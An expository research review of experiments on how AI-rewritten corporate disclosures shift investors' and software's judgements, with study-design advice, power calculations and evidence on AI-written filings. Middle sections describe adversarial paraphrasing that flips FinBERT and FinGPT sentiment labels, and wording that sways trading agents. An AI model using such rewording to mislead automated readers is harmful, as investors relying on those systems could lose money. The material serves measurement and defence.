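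Field experiments can measure what investors do in their ordinary setting. An abstract from the *Annual Conference* of the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research (ABFER) describes a field experiment on online calls between companies and investors. Companies with AI-generated summaries received 46% more questions than the control companies, and more of the questions came from less experienced investors. A similar experiment on tone would be hard to justify, because real investors could lose money on a version made misleading for the experiment.

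### Telling readers that AI wrote the text

Readers often cannot tell whether a model wrote a text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants could not reliably distinguish AI-written research abstracts from human-written or AI-edited ones. When the researchers disclosed each abstract's source, participants rated the AI-written ones lowest for quality.

A lower opinion of the text does not always make it less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read a message about a public policy. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling the author as an AI model or a human expert made no difference to the size of the shift, although most participants believed the label. By contrast, Niu, Wang and colleagues found that charity letters written or edited by AI raised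 donations, but the increase disappeared when readers learned that AI was involved.

The evidence closest to company disclosures comes from a University of Kansas study in which participants read a press release from a fictitious chocolate company whose bars had made people ill. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*, AI authorship made the response less credible. A company in a crisis has to persuade people that it cares, which may be harder if a machine wrote the apology. Sincerity matters less in an earnings release, so labeling one as AI-written might have less effect.

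The wording of the label can also affect readers. In a crowdfunding experiment, *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that people were less willing to pledge money when a statement about AI use had a very positive tone. The researchers attribute this to a suspicion of "AI washing", which made the project's creator seem less competent. Experimenters testing labels should use a plain one and keep it the same for every tone.

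### A sound design for disclosures

A computer should randomly assign each participant to read an original excerpt, a neutral rewrite of it or a rewrite that changes its tone. The main comparison is between the two rewrites, because the model produced both. Every company in the experiment needs all three versions, with similar numbers of readers for each. Otherwise, participants who read optimistic rewrites might happen to read about better companies.

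Participants can first forecast next year's earnings from a short table of figures, then read their version of the disclosure and revise the forecast. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) uses a similar sequence for pensions, in which people choose a portfolio, see an AI recommendation and may then change their choice. In an experiment on tone, readers of the neutral rewrite can also revise, so any tendency to change a forecast on a second look cancels out when the two groups are compared.

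A bonus for accuracy gives participants a reason to read carefully, but a poor payment rule can distort their answers. Takayanagi and colleagues paid 3,000 yen an hour to participants who got more than half of their predictions right and 2,000 yen to the rest, so someone already well above half had little to gain from trying harder. Huang, Wang and Chen paid extra to the best two of their three investors, and a contest like this can reward risky choices.

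The formula for scoring forecasts also matters. The experiment by Kim and co-authors asked how likely a company's earnings were to rise, on a scale from −5 to +5. The experiment's public registration, *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions* (Muhn, 2025), converts the answer to a number between 0 and 1 and measures its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if earnings rose and 0 if they did not. This is a reasonable measure of accuracy but would be a bad basis for pay, because it rewards exaggerated confidence. Someone who thinks a rise is 70% likely could reduce their expected distance from 0.42 to 0.30 by claiming to be certain instead of answering 0.7. If the bonus depends on the squared distance, the honest answer is best, with an expected squared distance of 0.21 compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty.

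After making their forecast, participants should answer a few questions about the figures, such as how much revenue changed, without being able to see the text. If readers of the optimistic version remember a smaller fall in revenue, the tone has affected their grasp of the facts. Experimenters should not exclude people who answer wrongly, because the tone may have caused the mistake, and the groups would no longer be comparable. A general attention check before the disclosure is a safer way to exclude careless participants.

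The experimenter should report how far the change in tone moved participants' forecasts and whether the forecasts ended up further from actual earnings. Experimenters can measure this immediately if they use past disclosures, because the actual earnings are already known, provided that the company is anonymous and participants cannot look up the earnings.

Error is much harder to measure than movement. Suppose forecasts from the neutral rewrite are right on average but typically miss by 50 cents for any one company, and optimism adds 10 cents to all of them. The average squared error rises, but for an 80% chance of detecting this the experimenter would need about

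(2.8 × 2 × 50 / 10)² ≈ 780

companies, even with unlimited readers for each. It is therefore sensible to make movement the main outcome and to report the change in error with its margin of uncertainty. A small experiment that finds no increase in error has not shown that the tone was harmless.

Readers can respond to the same tone in opposite ways. Tan, Wang and Zhou's *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) tested AI explanations in five tones. One participant felt more confident after reading a formal explanation, while another found the formal wording vague and became more sceptical. Reporting the spread of forecasts as well as the average would reveal such a split.

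Before collecting data, the experimenter should publish the main comparison, the outcome formulas, the rules for excluding people and the sample size. Muhn's registration includes the formulas and plans for 600 people in each of three groups, but omits the smallest effect the study could detect. With groups of that size, a simple comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations.

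After the experiment, researchers should tell participants that a model changed the wording and show them the original. This is especially important if the company is real, because participants might otherwise act on a false impression of it. Using fictitious or anonymous companies reduces this risk, as does keeping the rewritten versions private.

### How many people to recruit

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

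*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the expected difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. The value 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

| Standardised effect (*d*) | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 189 |
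| 0.3 | 175 | 525 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,176 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 4,704 |

Matera's simulated effect of optimism was about 9% of a standard deviation, which would take more than 1,800 people per group to detect. But that standard deviation describes differences between companies, and forecasts by people who read about the same company will usually vary less. If their forecasts have a standard deviation of 45 cents, Matera's effect of 14 cents on a $40 share is a standardised effect of 0.31, which would take fewer people to detect. A pilot study can measure the spread before the experimenter chooses a sample size.

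Asking participants for a forecast before they read also reduces how many are needed. If their first and final forecasts have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half the variation in the second (0.7² = 0.49), so 90 people per group give about the same precision as 175 would without the adjustment.

Asking each person for several judgments adds less information than the number of judgments suggests. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 people each judged four pieces of financial advice, written in the style of an AI system, an expert or an online community. The researchers kept the facts, figures and recommendation the same and varied whether the source label was correct, wrong or missing, with each person seeing only one kind of labelling. If one person's judgments have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the 1,140 judgments give only about as much information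 as 600 independent ones for testing the labels.

Readers can also misread published power calculations. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) recruited 240 people in four groups of 60, enough to detect an effect of 0.37. That figure fits a comparison between two halves of the sample, 120 people each. A comparison between two groups of 60 could reliably detect only effects of about 0.51 or larger.

Testing whether a label weakens the effect of tone requires far more participants. If optimism has an effect of 0.3 without a label and 0.15 with one, detecting the difference takes about 1,400 people in each of four groups, eight times the usual number. Most experimenters would do better to use one labelling condition throughout.

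### Whether students and online panels can stand in for investors

Students may be poor substitutes for professionals. If Takayanagi and colleagues had tested only the students, they would have concluded that promotional language makes no difference. The two groups also gave different reasons for their predictions. Professionals looked for results that differed from the market's expectations, while students paid more attention to simple growth in earnings per share. Both groups had perfect scores on a financial literacy test, so a high score does not show that someone reads like an analyst. The professionals were also part-time doctoral students, although each had more than five years' experience in finance.

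Dimes argues that master's students in sustainability reporting resemble the analysts they will soon become, but concedes that their choices in the experiment had no consequences. The argument is fair for using advanced students to study junior analysts, but weaker for experienced ones, since the three professionals in Takayanagi's experiment with more than ten years in finance changed only 15.6% of their predictions after reading GPT-4's texts.

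Online panels are a better match for private investors if the experimenter screens participants. *Annie, Are You Okay?* used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and admitted only US residents who had invested in shares and said they were familiar with the market. Of the 240 participants, 92% currently held shares and 63% described themselves as beginners or intermediate investors. They earned $13.30 an hour. At that rate, paying 525 people for a fifteen-minute study would cost about $1,750, plus the website's fees.

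People on online panels such as Prolific differ from the general public. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), most Prolific participants scored near the maximum on a five-question financial literacy test. If less knowledgeable investors respond more strongly to positive tone, such a sample will understate the effect on those investors. Experimenters can recruit a set number of participants at each level of financial knowledge, measuring that knowledge before participants read the disclosure.

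*Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports that nearly half of the 2,175 private investors surveyed already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. Some participants in an experiment will probably paste the text into a chatbot too, unless the page prevents copying. An experiment that stops them measures how tone affects people who read the words themselves. This is the right test of human judgment, but it may not reflect how the same people invest.

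## Measuring the effect on software that reads disclosures

An experimenter can test rewritten disclosures on software as well as on people. If a trading program or an AI adviser acts on the text, its response is the outcome that matters. If the software only stands in for people, the experimenter also has to show that people respond the same way, because they often respond differently.

### Why word lists, classifiers and language models respond differently

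A word-list method counts only the words on its list, so deleting one negative word from a 1,000-word text raises the score by about 0.001, regardless of the rest of the text. The same text always gets the same score.

A trained sentiment classifier such as FinBERT assigns a probability to each of three labels (positive, neutral and negative) and reports the most likely one. If a rewrite lowers the probability of "positive" from 51% to 49%, the label may change even though the assessment has hardly changed. A fall from 95% to 55% is much larger but does not change the label. Experimenters should therefore record the probabilities as well as the labels.

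A general-purpose language model reads the disclosure along with an instruction and sometimes other documents or notes about the user. It can summarise the text, rate it or recommend a trade, and it may treat tone as evidence. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one reason models gave for preferring one company to another was that the statements about the preferred company had a more positive tone.

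Sentiment scores from different kinds of software are not interchangeable. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven language models from different companies score managers' answers in 1,946 earnings calls. The average correlation between two models' sentiment rankings was 0.85, but the models' combined score correlated at only about 0.3 with a word-list score. A rewrite could therefore change one kind of score a lot and barely affect the other.

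The models agreed much less when asked to count specific terms, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text. The average correlation fell to 0.23, although this task sounds easier. Experimenters who want a word count should use an ordinary program.

### Rewording that defeats sentiment scores

In *Sentiment Spin* (2023), Leippold used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to reword sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a standard collection of financial sentences labelled by people for sentiment. The rewording caused word-list scoring to fail for close to 99% of the negative sentences. Models that take context into account, such as BERT, were robust to the rewording.

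Rewriting can also change word-list scores unintentionally. DIGIT reports that researchers had GPT-4 rephrase 50,000 tweets and scored both versions with VADER, a word-list method. The scores of positive and negative tweets both moved towards neutral. The student essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment became more emotional when models revised them, so the direction of the shift depends on the text and the task. An experiment on software therefore needs its own neutral rewrite to compare with the optimistic one. If the original scores +0.05, the neutral rewrite +0.03 and the optimistic one +0.06, comparing the optimistic rewrite with the original would miss two-thirds of the effect of tone.

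Trained classifiers were also vulnerable. *Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Turetken, 2024) tested FinBERT and FinGPT, another financial language model, on GPT-4o paraphrases of sentences from three public datasets. A journal version followed in 2026. The table shows how often the paraphrases changed the label, as reported in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, tommijohnsen's review of the journal version.

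| Dataset | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | Low forties |
| SEntFiN (news headlines) | 50% | Low forties |

When sentences from the Financial PhraseBank were paraphrased, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. Both models had trained on the original sentences, which partly explains their high initial scores. The researchers also selected paraphrases that were likely to change the label, so these drops are a worst case, and ordinary rewrites would change fewer labels.

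GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the meaning and facts of each sentence, and it then checked that the sentiment was unchanged. As in Matera's experiment, the same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, and a sentiment check can miss a change of fact. In the review's main example, the paraphrase of "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" omits "10 percent". A reader can work out the percentage from the other two figures, but the paraphrase would fail a check that all figures were kept.

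The review describes errors that people would rarely make. FinBERT treated a narrower loss as good news, but a loss that "fell" as bad news. It also marked a neutral sales forecast as negative when the paraphrase said sales would "fall between" two amounts. Both models had trouble with comparisons that lacked a word such as "up" or "down". The lack of such words can't explain every error, because a classifier can still label the paraphrase about operating profit neutral even though it contains both "increased" and "up".

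The two models tended to fail in different ways. FinGPT's label changes were mostly from positive to neutral, while over 20% of FinBERT's positive labels on the Financial PhraseBank became negative. As tommijohnsen points out, a neutral label only cancels a trade, whereas a negative one can reverse it. Experiments should therefore report which labels replaced which, as well as the total number of changes.

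Classifiers can also miss changes in meaning. In *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026), one AI agent selected 317 news sentences with a named entity and a quantified measure, and another reversed their financial meaning. FinBERT gave 90.85% of the reversed sentences the same label as the originals. An unchanged FinBERT score is therefore poor evidence that a rewrite preserved the facts. Before using a classifier, experimenters should test whether its label stays the same for paraphrases and changes when the meaning is reversed.

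### Tone, news and an irrelevant detail about the office

*Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026) is the most direct recent test of language models. Khaybullina gave six small open-weight models invented earnings announcements and asked whether the share price would react positively or negatively the next day. She separately reversed the recent share-price trend, the tone of a short commentary and the earnings surprise. She turned a beat into a miss by raising analysts' forecasts while keeping actual earnings the same.

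The commentary was a sentence such as "I feel optimistic about this announcement" or its pessimistic counterpart. The prompt labelled it as an opinion with no additional facts, so it should not have affected the models' answers. In a separate control, Khaybullina changed an irrelevant detail, the colour of an office. The table shows the average size of the change in each model's score for a positive reaction, in percentage points, and how often the model correctly identified whether earnings had beaten the forecast.

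| Model (parameters) | Tone | Office detail | Earnings surprise | Recognised a beat or miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 4.3 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 55% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 30.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 64% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 6.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 45.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 (7.6 billion) | 10.9 | 5.7 | 86.8 | 96% |

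Tone had a larger effect than the earnings surprise in five of the six models, but that count overstates the evidence. In two of the five, the office detail had a larger effect than tone, so their responses to tone may be little more than general instability. Most of the small models also did hardly better than chance at identifying whether earnings had beaten or missed expectations, and a model can't weigh a surprise properly if it can't identify it. Phi-3.5-mini is the most worrying case because it usually identified the surprise and still responded far more to the opinion.

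The largest model relied mainly on the news, but tone still interfered. When Khaybullina removed the commentary, the effect of reversing the surprise rose from 86.9 to 96.9 points in announcements with the same section order. The results show that tone alone can change a model's forecast. They are a poor guide to how much tone would affect current frontier models, because the models tested are far smaller and adding a sentence of opinion is a cruder change than rewriting a whole disclosure.

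Larger studies of framing suggest that the problem extends beyond such small models. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes the same probabilities as gains or as losses and asks seven models for a recommendation. The recommendation changed in 32.41% of 6,644 cases, much more often than when the models answered the same wording twice. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 42 were switches between yes and no. An experiment that forced a yes-or-no answer would have missed most of this pattern. In a matched comparison, converting the probabilities to one standard form before asking for a recommendation reduced the changes from 34.20% to 6.68%.

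Access to more information does not reliably remove the effect of wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), wording still affected most of the models, even though they could open up to four cards of further information before choosing. The study also cites research that found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, largely insensitive to such framing. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), earlier work on language models often confuses framing with persuasion or changes of fact, so published effects of "framing" may include the effects of different information.

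### Why an excerpt can give the wrong answer

A passage may affect a model's output in a short excerpt but not in the complete document. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested this on 20 real annual reports, each containing a specific disclosure, such as a legal settlement or how close the company was to breaching the terms of a loan. They replaced the disclosure with a neutral paragraph of the same length and measured the change in how likely the model was to recommend selling the shares, on a scale from 0 to 1.

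| Edit | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure removed from a short excerpt | 0.037 | −0.003 to 0.079 |
| Disclosure removed from the complete filing | 0.000 | −0.003 to 0.003 |
| Placebo edit elsewhere in the complete filing | 0.001 | Not given |

When the researchers asked directly, the model produced the disclosed facts from all 20 complete filings, but it did not use them in its judgement. This part of the study was exploratory, and the interval for the excerpts just included zero. For the 16 disclosures that were clearly bad news, the effect was 0.042 and the interval excluded zero. The model tested here was the largest open-weight model in the study, with 27 billion parameters. A model a third of its size did not respond to the real disclosures, even in excerpts.

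A complete filing also contains more facts about the company, which might justify giving one disclosure less weight. Liu and Liu's main experiment rules out this explanation by surrounding an invented risk disclosure with text that has nothing to do with the company. For their main model, the disclosure raised the probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points in a text of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 0.5 points at 8,000 tokens and 0.4 points at 128,000. The effect on the 27-billion-parameter model fell from 10.5 points to 3.4, so a more capable model keeps more of the effect.

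Liu and Liu removed information, whereas an experiment on tone rewords it, so their results do not measure the effect of tone. But if removing a whole disclosure from a long filing makes no difference, changing its tone probably won't either. An AI model that rewrites a complete report, however, changes hundreds of sentences, which may have an effect together even if each has little influence. An experimenter can separate these cases by testing a rewritten excerpt alone, that excerpt inside the original filing, and a complete rewritten filing. Prepared remarks of 3,000 words are only about 4,000 tokens, so results for excerpts may apply better to earnings calls than to annual reports.

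### Controls worth copying

Most of Liu and Liu's controls have a close equivalent for tone.

| Their control | What it rules out | Equivalent for tone |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral replacement of equal length | An effect of length | Neutral rewrite of equal length |
| Same edit to an unrelated passage | An effect of editing as such | Rewording a passage that should not matter, such as a list of offices |
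| Separate question about the disclosed facts | Failure to find the passage | Same factual questions about every version |
| Same question after removing the disclosure | Answers from memory | Asking the model to identify the company |
| Filings newer than the model's training data | Knowledge of what happened next | The same |

In both versions of the real filings, the researchers also deleted other passages that repeated the disclosure's distinctive figures. Repetition matters for tone as well, because the model will read both wordings if an experimenter makes the letter to shareholders more optimistic but leaves the same news in its original wording ten pages later.

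The main experiment used five neutral replacements for each disclosure, because any single replacement can shift the model's answer in its own way. The same approach works for rewrites. If *J* is the model's judgement, then

effect of tone = *J*(optimistic rewrite) − average *J* over several neutral rewrites.

Suppose the model gives a 62% probability of recommending a purchase after reading the optimistic version, and 54%, 55%, 56%, 57% and 58% after reading five neutral ones. The neutral average is 56%, so the effect is 6 percentage points. With a single neutral rewrite, the experimenter could have found anything from 4 to 8 points. Rewording alone also changes the probability, but each neutral version differs from the average of the other four by at most 2.5 points, so 6 points is clearly more than the usual effect of rewording.

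Even if a model is set to give the same answer every time it reads the same text, it can give a different answer to another neutral wording of that text.

### What else shifts a language model's judgement

The role a user gives a model can change how it reads a disclosure. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rate 3,575 company filings from −1 to +1. They told the models to keep this score neutral and let a separate score reflect the investor's preferences. The four roles with the strongest effects, including short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), still moved the neutral score by 0.20 on average.

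Most of the role's effect on the scores came from how the models interpreted passages, rather than which passages they looked up. When every role received the same passages, 69% of the effect remained. Describing the same outlook as a remembered fact about the user, instead of as the model's own role, weakened the effect but did not remove it. An AI adviser with a memory could therefore give two investors different "neutral" readings of one report. Experimenters should use the same role for every version and start each test without memory of earlier ones.

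Models also follow opinions stated in the text. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave 18 models analysts' reports of about 4,000 tokens, with or without the opening sentence that stated the analyst's rating. Including that sentence raised GPT-5's agreement with the analyst from 87.4% to 94.6%. Because 72% of the ratings were bullish, a model that always answered "bullish" would already agree 72% of the time. Models also tended to follow false ratings that contradicted the rest of the report. A rewrite that adds an explicit recommendation could therefore affect a model's answer for reasons other than tone.

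Many AI systems summarise a long document before they assess it, and the summary can remove or strengthen a change of tone. In Liu and Liu's experiment, the disclosure had no influence on a system that summarised the filing in sections, even in the shortest texts, because the system's notes omitted it. Asking for the relevant facts immediately before the decision, with the full filing still available, raised the disclosure's influence in the longest texts to 8.5 percentage points.

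Lee and colleagues found that summaries from some models moved investment judgements in a bullish direction, while those from others moved them in a bearish one. Telling the model to keep comparisons and caveats reduced the share of changed judgements for MD&A sections by about a third, to 21.2%, still three times the share that changed on rereading alone. An experiment that includes a summary therefore needs to put a neutral rewrite through the same summarising step.

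The choice of model can also change the apparent size of an effect. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, all seven models' sentiment scores had the same kind of relationship with share returns, but the estimated strength of that relationship varied by up to 60%. Some models also scored consistently higher than others. Scoring all versions with the same model cancels these constant differences, and repeating the test with models from several companies shows whether the result depends on a particular model. A model's reported confidence is not a useful check, because models agreed no more often when they reported high confidence.

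### When software can stand in for people

Before people take part in an experiment, a language model can help find faults in it, such as an ambiguous question or a version that gives away the purpose of the study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes this kind of use and treats simulated answers as evidence about the questionnaire, which human participants will still have to answer.

Using the simulated answers as the result is much riskier. *UnexpectedParrots* describes research in which different models gave different patterns of answers when given the same description of a participant. Only one model reproduced the simple expectation that wording affects economists less than laypeople. Models can also avoid mistakes that people make. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, human advisers endorsed fraudulent investments 13–14% of the time, while the seven AI systems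 never did, so a test on those systems would have suggested that people never do either.

Running a model many times does not fix this. A thousand answers from one model can give a very precise estimate of how that model responds, but they are not a sample of a thousand investors. Prompting it to act as a cautious pensioner or a day trader will make the answers more varied, but they may not vary as real people's do. There is better reason to think Matera's forecasting model represents analysts, because it was trained on their actual forecasts, but it can also be wrong about texts unlike those in its training data.

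A better test compares simulated investors with the individuals they are supposed to represent. *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026) uses three months of simulated trading by 80 volunteers and compares seven versions of language models with a baseline that always predicts no trade. If people trade on only one day in ten, this baseline is right 90% of the time without using any information about them, so 90% accuracy would not be evidence that a model captures their behaviour.

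A model's training data may include how a real company fared, and removing the company's name is not enough to keep that information from affecting the model's output. In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model identified the exact company for 66% of the transcripts in which researchers had masked identifying details. Given only a company's name and the date, it predicted later corrections to the accounts almost as well as it did from the full transcript. An optimistic rewrite might not affect such a model's output if its training data showed that the company later did badly, while a person reading the same anonymous text would have only the text to judge by.

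The safest way to justify using software in place of people in a study of tone is with a human experiment on the same kind of disclosure. The experimenter can give both groups of versions to people and to the model, and check that the model reproduces the effect of tone on each kind of reader. Agreement on which company looks better is weaker evidence, because people and a model could rank companies the same way and still respond differently to optimism.

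### When software is the reader at risk

If a program trades on a disclosure or advises someone who does, its response can cost investors money even if people would have responded differently. A test of such a program should use the complete system, with its usual documents, instructions and summarising step, and measure the final decision. In one experiment described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), 69% of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. In another, changing how market data was presented, without changing any numbers, shifted the prices that AI agents set.

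klementoninvesting, in *tripping up sentiment indicators*, argues that it is difficult to exploit weaknesses in hedge funds' sentiment models, because the funds use official news feeds that an attacker would have to break into. This is a good argument about outsiders, but a company writes its own disclosures and sends them through those official channels. It therefore offers little protection against a company that adapts its language to machine readers.

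Several safeguards can reduce the risk, though none removes it. A firm can train its classifier on paraphrases as well as original sentences, or combine classifiers of different designs so that one program's mistake is less likely to decide a trade. It can also use a separate program to compare the figures, and send a disclosure to a person if the tone and the figures point in opposite directions. It could also convert every sentence to a standard form before scoring it, but tommijohnsen notes that financial language has no agreed standard form.

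A firm can check later whether wording affected a trading decision if it stores the exact text, instructions and model version behind that decision. It can then rerun the decision with several neutral rewrites of the text and see whether the trade would have been the same. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found only one system that logged the path from evidence to trade.

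## AI-written language in real company disclosures

Companies now use language models to draft disclosures, and the passages that detectors attribute to AI tend to sound more positive than the rest. It is still unclear whether the extra optimism misleads investors. A study of ten years of earnings calls suggests that managers with the most reason to mislead use AI less. Companies were already choosing words for their effect on software before chatbots existed.

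### Writing for machine readers

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, tested whether companies change their wording when software is likely to read it. They measured machine readership with the SEC's record of downloads from EDGAR. In their earlier working paper (2020), they counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day or if the record identified it as a web crawler. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of the total. Five of the ten institutional investors with the most downloads were quantitative hedge funds such as Two Sigma and Citadel.

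A company can't know how many machines will download a report before publishing it, so the researchers estimated the report's expected machine readership from downloads of the company's filings over roughly the previous year. Using earlier downloads also rules out the possibility that the report's unusual wording led machines to download it.

The publication of Loughran and McDonald's financial word list in 2011 made it possible to test whether companies write for machines. Once investors' programs used the list, its negative words could lower a company's score. If companies write for machines, those with the most machine readers should have started to avoid these words after 2011, with no similar change for negative words in the older Harvard dictionary. The 324,607 filings from 2004 to 2016 fit this prediction. Companies with many and few machine readers followed the same trend until 2011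 and then diverged. After 2011, a one-standard-deviation increase in machine readership was associated with about one fewer listed negative word per thousand than before, compared with an average of 16. Use of the Harvard dictionary's negative words did not fall.

The Harvard comparison is a weaker control than it seems. Many of Harvard's negative words are ordinary business terms, so if a company's business improved, its score on the financial list would also fall more than its Harvard score. Better news could therefore explain the result if it came mainly to companies with many machine readers, which tend to be large. The researchers reduce this risk by controlling for profitability, sales growth and share returns.

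They also list the words whose use fell most, including "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement". A company can easily replace "declined" with "was lower", but one that stops using "restatement" may have had nothing to restate. The list is based on a comparison of all filings before 2011 with all later ones, and the earlier period includes the 2008 financial crisis, so it is poor evidence that companies avoided the words on purpose.

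The published article adds a second test based on the release of BERT in 2018. As in the first test, the release should affect the wording of companies with many machine readers more than that of others. The SEC stopped publishing its download records after June 2017, but the article also measures readership by the share of a company owned by investors equipped with AI. The researchers conclude that both events support their explanation. The effect was stronger in companies that needed outside finance and in those with a low risk of lawsuits, as we would expect if managers weigh the benefits of a better score against the costs.

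Writing for machines can also make a disclosure clearer. *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters*, from the law firm Cooley, recommends stating that a measure of profit increased 12% rather than citing "meaningful progress". It also warns that AI can detect hedges such as "may" and "could", and suggests adding specific context. A company that deleted the hedges instead would make a firmer promise.

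### How much of the text AI writes

Estimates of AI writing vary widely by document type. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 537,413 corporate press releases on three distribution services. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites an estimate of AI writing in new text for several kinds of investor disclosure. For comparison, *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) applied Pangram, a commercial detector, to 32,516 reports by financial analysts.

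| Text | Period | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% of text |
| Press releases on PR Newswire | September 2024 | About 16% of text |
| New text in investor disclosures | 2024 | Up to 4.5% of text |
| Analysts' reports | 2023–2024 | 0.3% of reports contain some |

The high figures for press releases are weak evidence of how much AI-written language appears in earnings reports. The services that distribute press releases also carry announcements from small private companies, about products as well as results. Lawyers and senior managers usually review a listed company's report, and they may reject or rewrite an AI draft.

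These figures are already old. *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, November 2025) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were using AI for first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings. ON Semiconductor's finance chief said the request to the AI is now "Write the whole section for me." A 2025 survey cited by CommPRO found that nearly 60% of investor-relations staff used AI in their work, though they may use it for research as well as drafting. UK research covered by DIGIT found that few companies were using generative AI to produce their corporate reports.

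Counting typical AI phrases is an unreliable way to identify AI-written text. According to Fortune (2026), Barron's found the construction "it's not X, it's Y" in 208 company documents in 2025, a sharp increase. For example, the chief executive of Synopsys called the engineering of AI's future "not just a software challenge, it's a physics challenge". But people also use this construction, and they may pick it up from AI text they have read.

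### False positives in calls from before chatbots

*More Than Human* (2026), which Xiaoyu Wang of Peking University presented in April, uses large language models to detect AI-written text in the presentations on earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. It reports that such text is widespread and increasingly common across companies and industries. The sample's early years predate ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Companies had no practical way to write their prepared remarks with AI in 2015, so nearly every passage a detector flags in a call from that year is a false positive.

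Liang and colleagues used earlier press releases in the same way. Their method estimated that AI wrote 2–3% of the text in releases from before ChatGPT existed, so only the excess over that level is evidence of AI writing. The excess could still underestimate AI use. Their estimates levelled off in late 2023, which may mean that companies stopped adopting AI or that newer models had become harder to detect.

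Even a low false-positive rate can matter when AI text is rare. Suppose a detector flags 2% of passages in 2015 and 6% in 2024, and catches 90% of AI text. The same correction that applies to an LLM judge gives a true share of

(0.06 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 4.5%.

About a third of the passages flagged as AI-written in 2024 were written by people. If detectors tend to mistake upbeat human writing for AI, these misflagged passages could create a false difference in tone. For example, if they contain six more positive words per thousand than other text, and the passages AI did write contain no more than usual, the flagged text will still average about two more. Researchers can check for this by comparing the tone of flagged and unflagged passages in the calls from before chatbots.

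A percentage increase can also mislead when the starting level consists of false positives. Giulia Redigolo and Niccolò Marcarini examined more than five million sentences from the risk sections of US companies' reports from 2019 to 2024. According to Esade's *When AI writes risk*, AI-generated sentences increased by 38% after ChatGPT's launch. If the detector had wrongly flagged 5% of sentences before the launch, a 38% increase would bring the figure to 6.9%, and AI would account for only about two sentences in a hundred.

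Managers' answers to analysts provide another control. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* (Irons, 2025) used two commercial detectors and found that AI-like text became more common in prepared remarks after GPT-4's release in early 2023, but not in managers' answers. If the detectors had only been picking up new business jargon, the answers should have changed too.

Jujun Huang of Binghamton University and co-authors found a similar contrast without using a detector to classify each passage. Ammann (2026), in *Will AI make corporate communication sound the same?*, reports that companies' presentations used very similar language, while their live answers remained distinct. Companies can also copy one another's scripts without AI, so the similarity doesn't prove that AI wrote them.

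### More positive text and managers' motives

*More Than Human* finds that AI-written passages on earnings calls are more positive and use more sophisticated language than human-written ones. Irons also finds a more positive tone, along with less uncertainty and more statements about the future. The two studies use different detectors, so the more positive tone is less likely to be the result of an error in one detector.

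Neither result shows that AI made a given company sound more positive. Irons finds that AI-like text is more common among smaller and younger companies, which may have more growth to report. A company could also use AI for sections that are positive anyway, such as a new product description, and have its lawyers write about a lawsuit. Comparing each company's passages with its own earlier ones on the same subject would reduce both problems.

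In its most reassuring result, *More Than Human* finds that managers with stronger incentives to distort investors' perceptions tended to use less AI-generated text. If managers used AI mainly for spin, we would expect the opposite. The paper concludes that AI does not appear to help managers mislead investors strategically.

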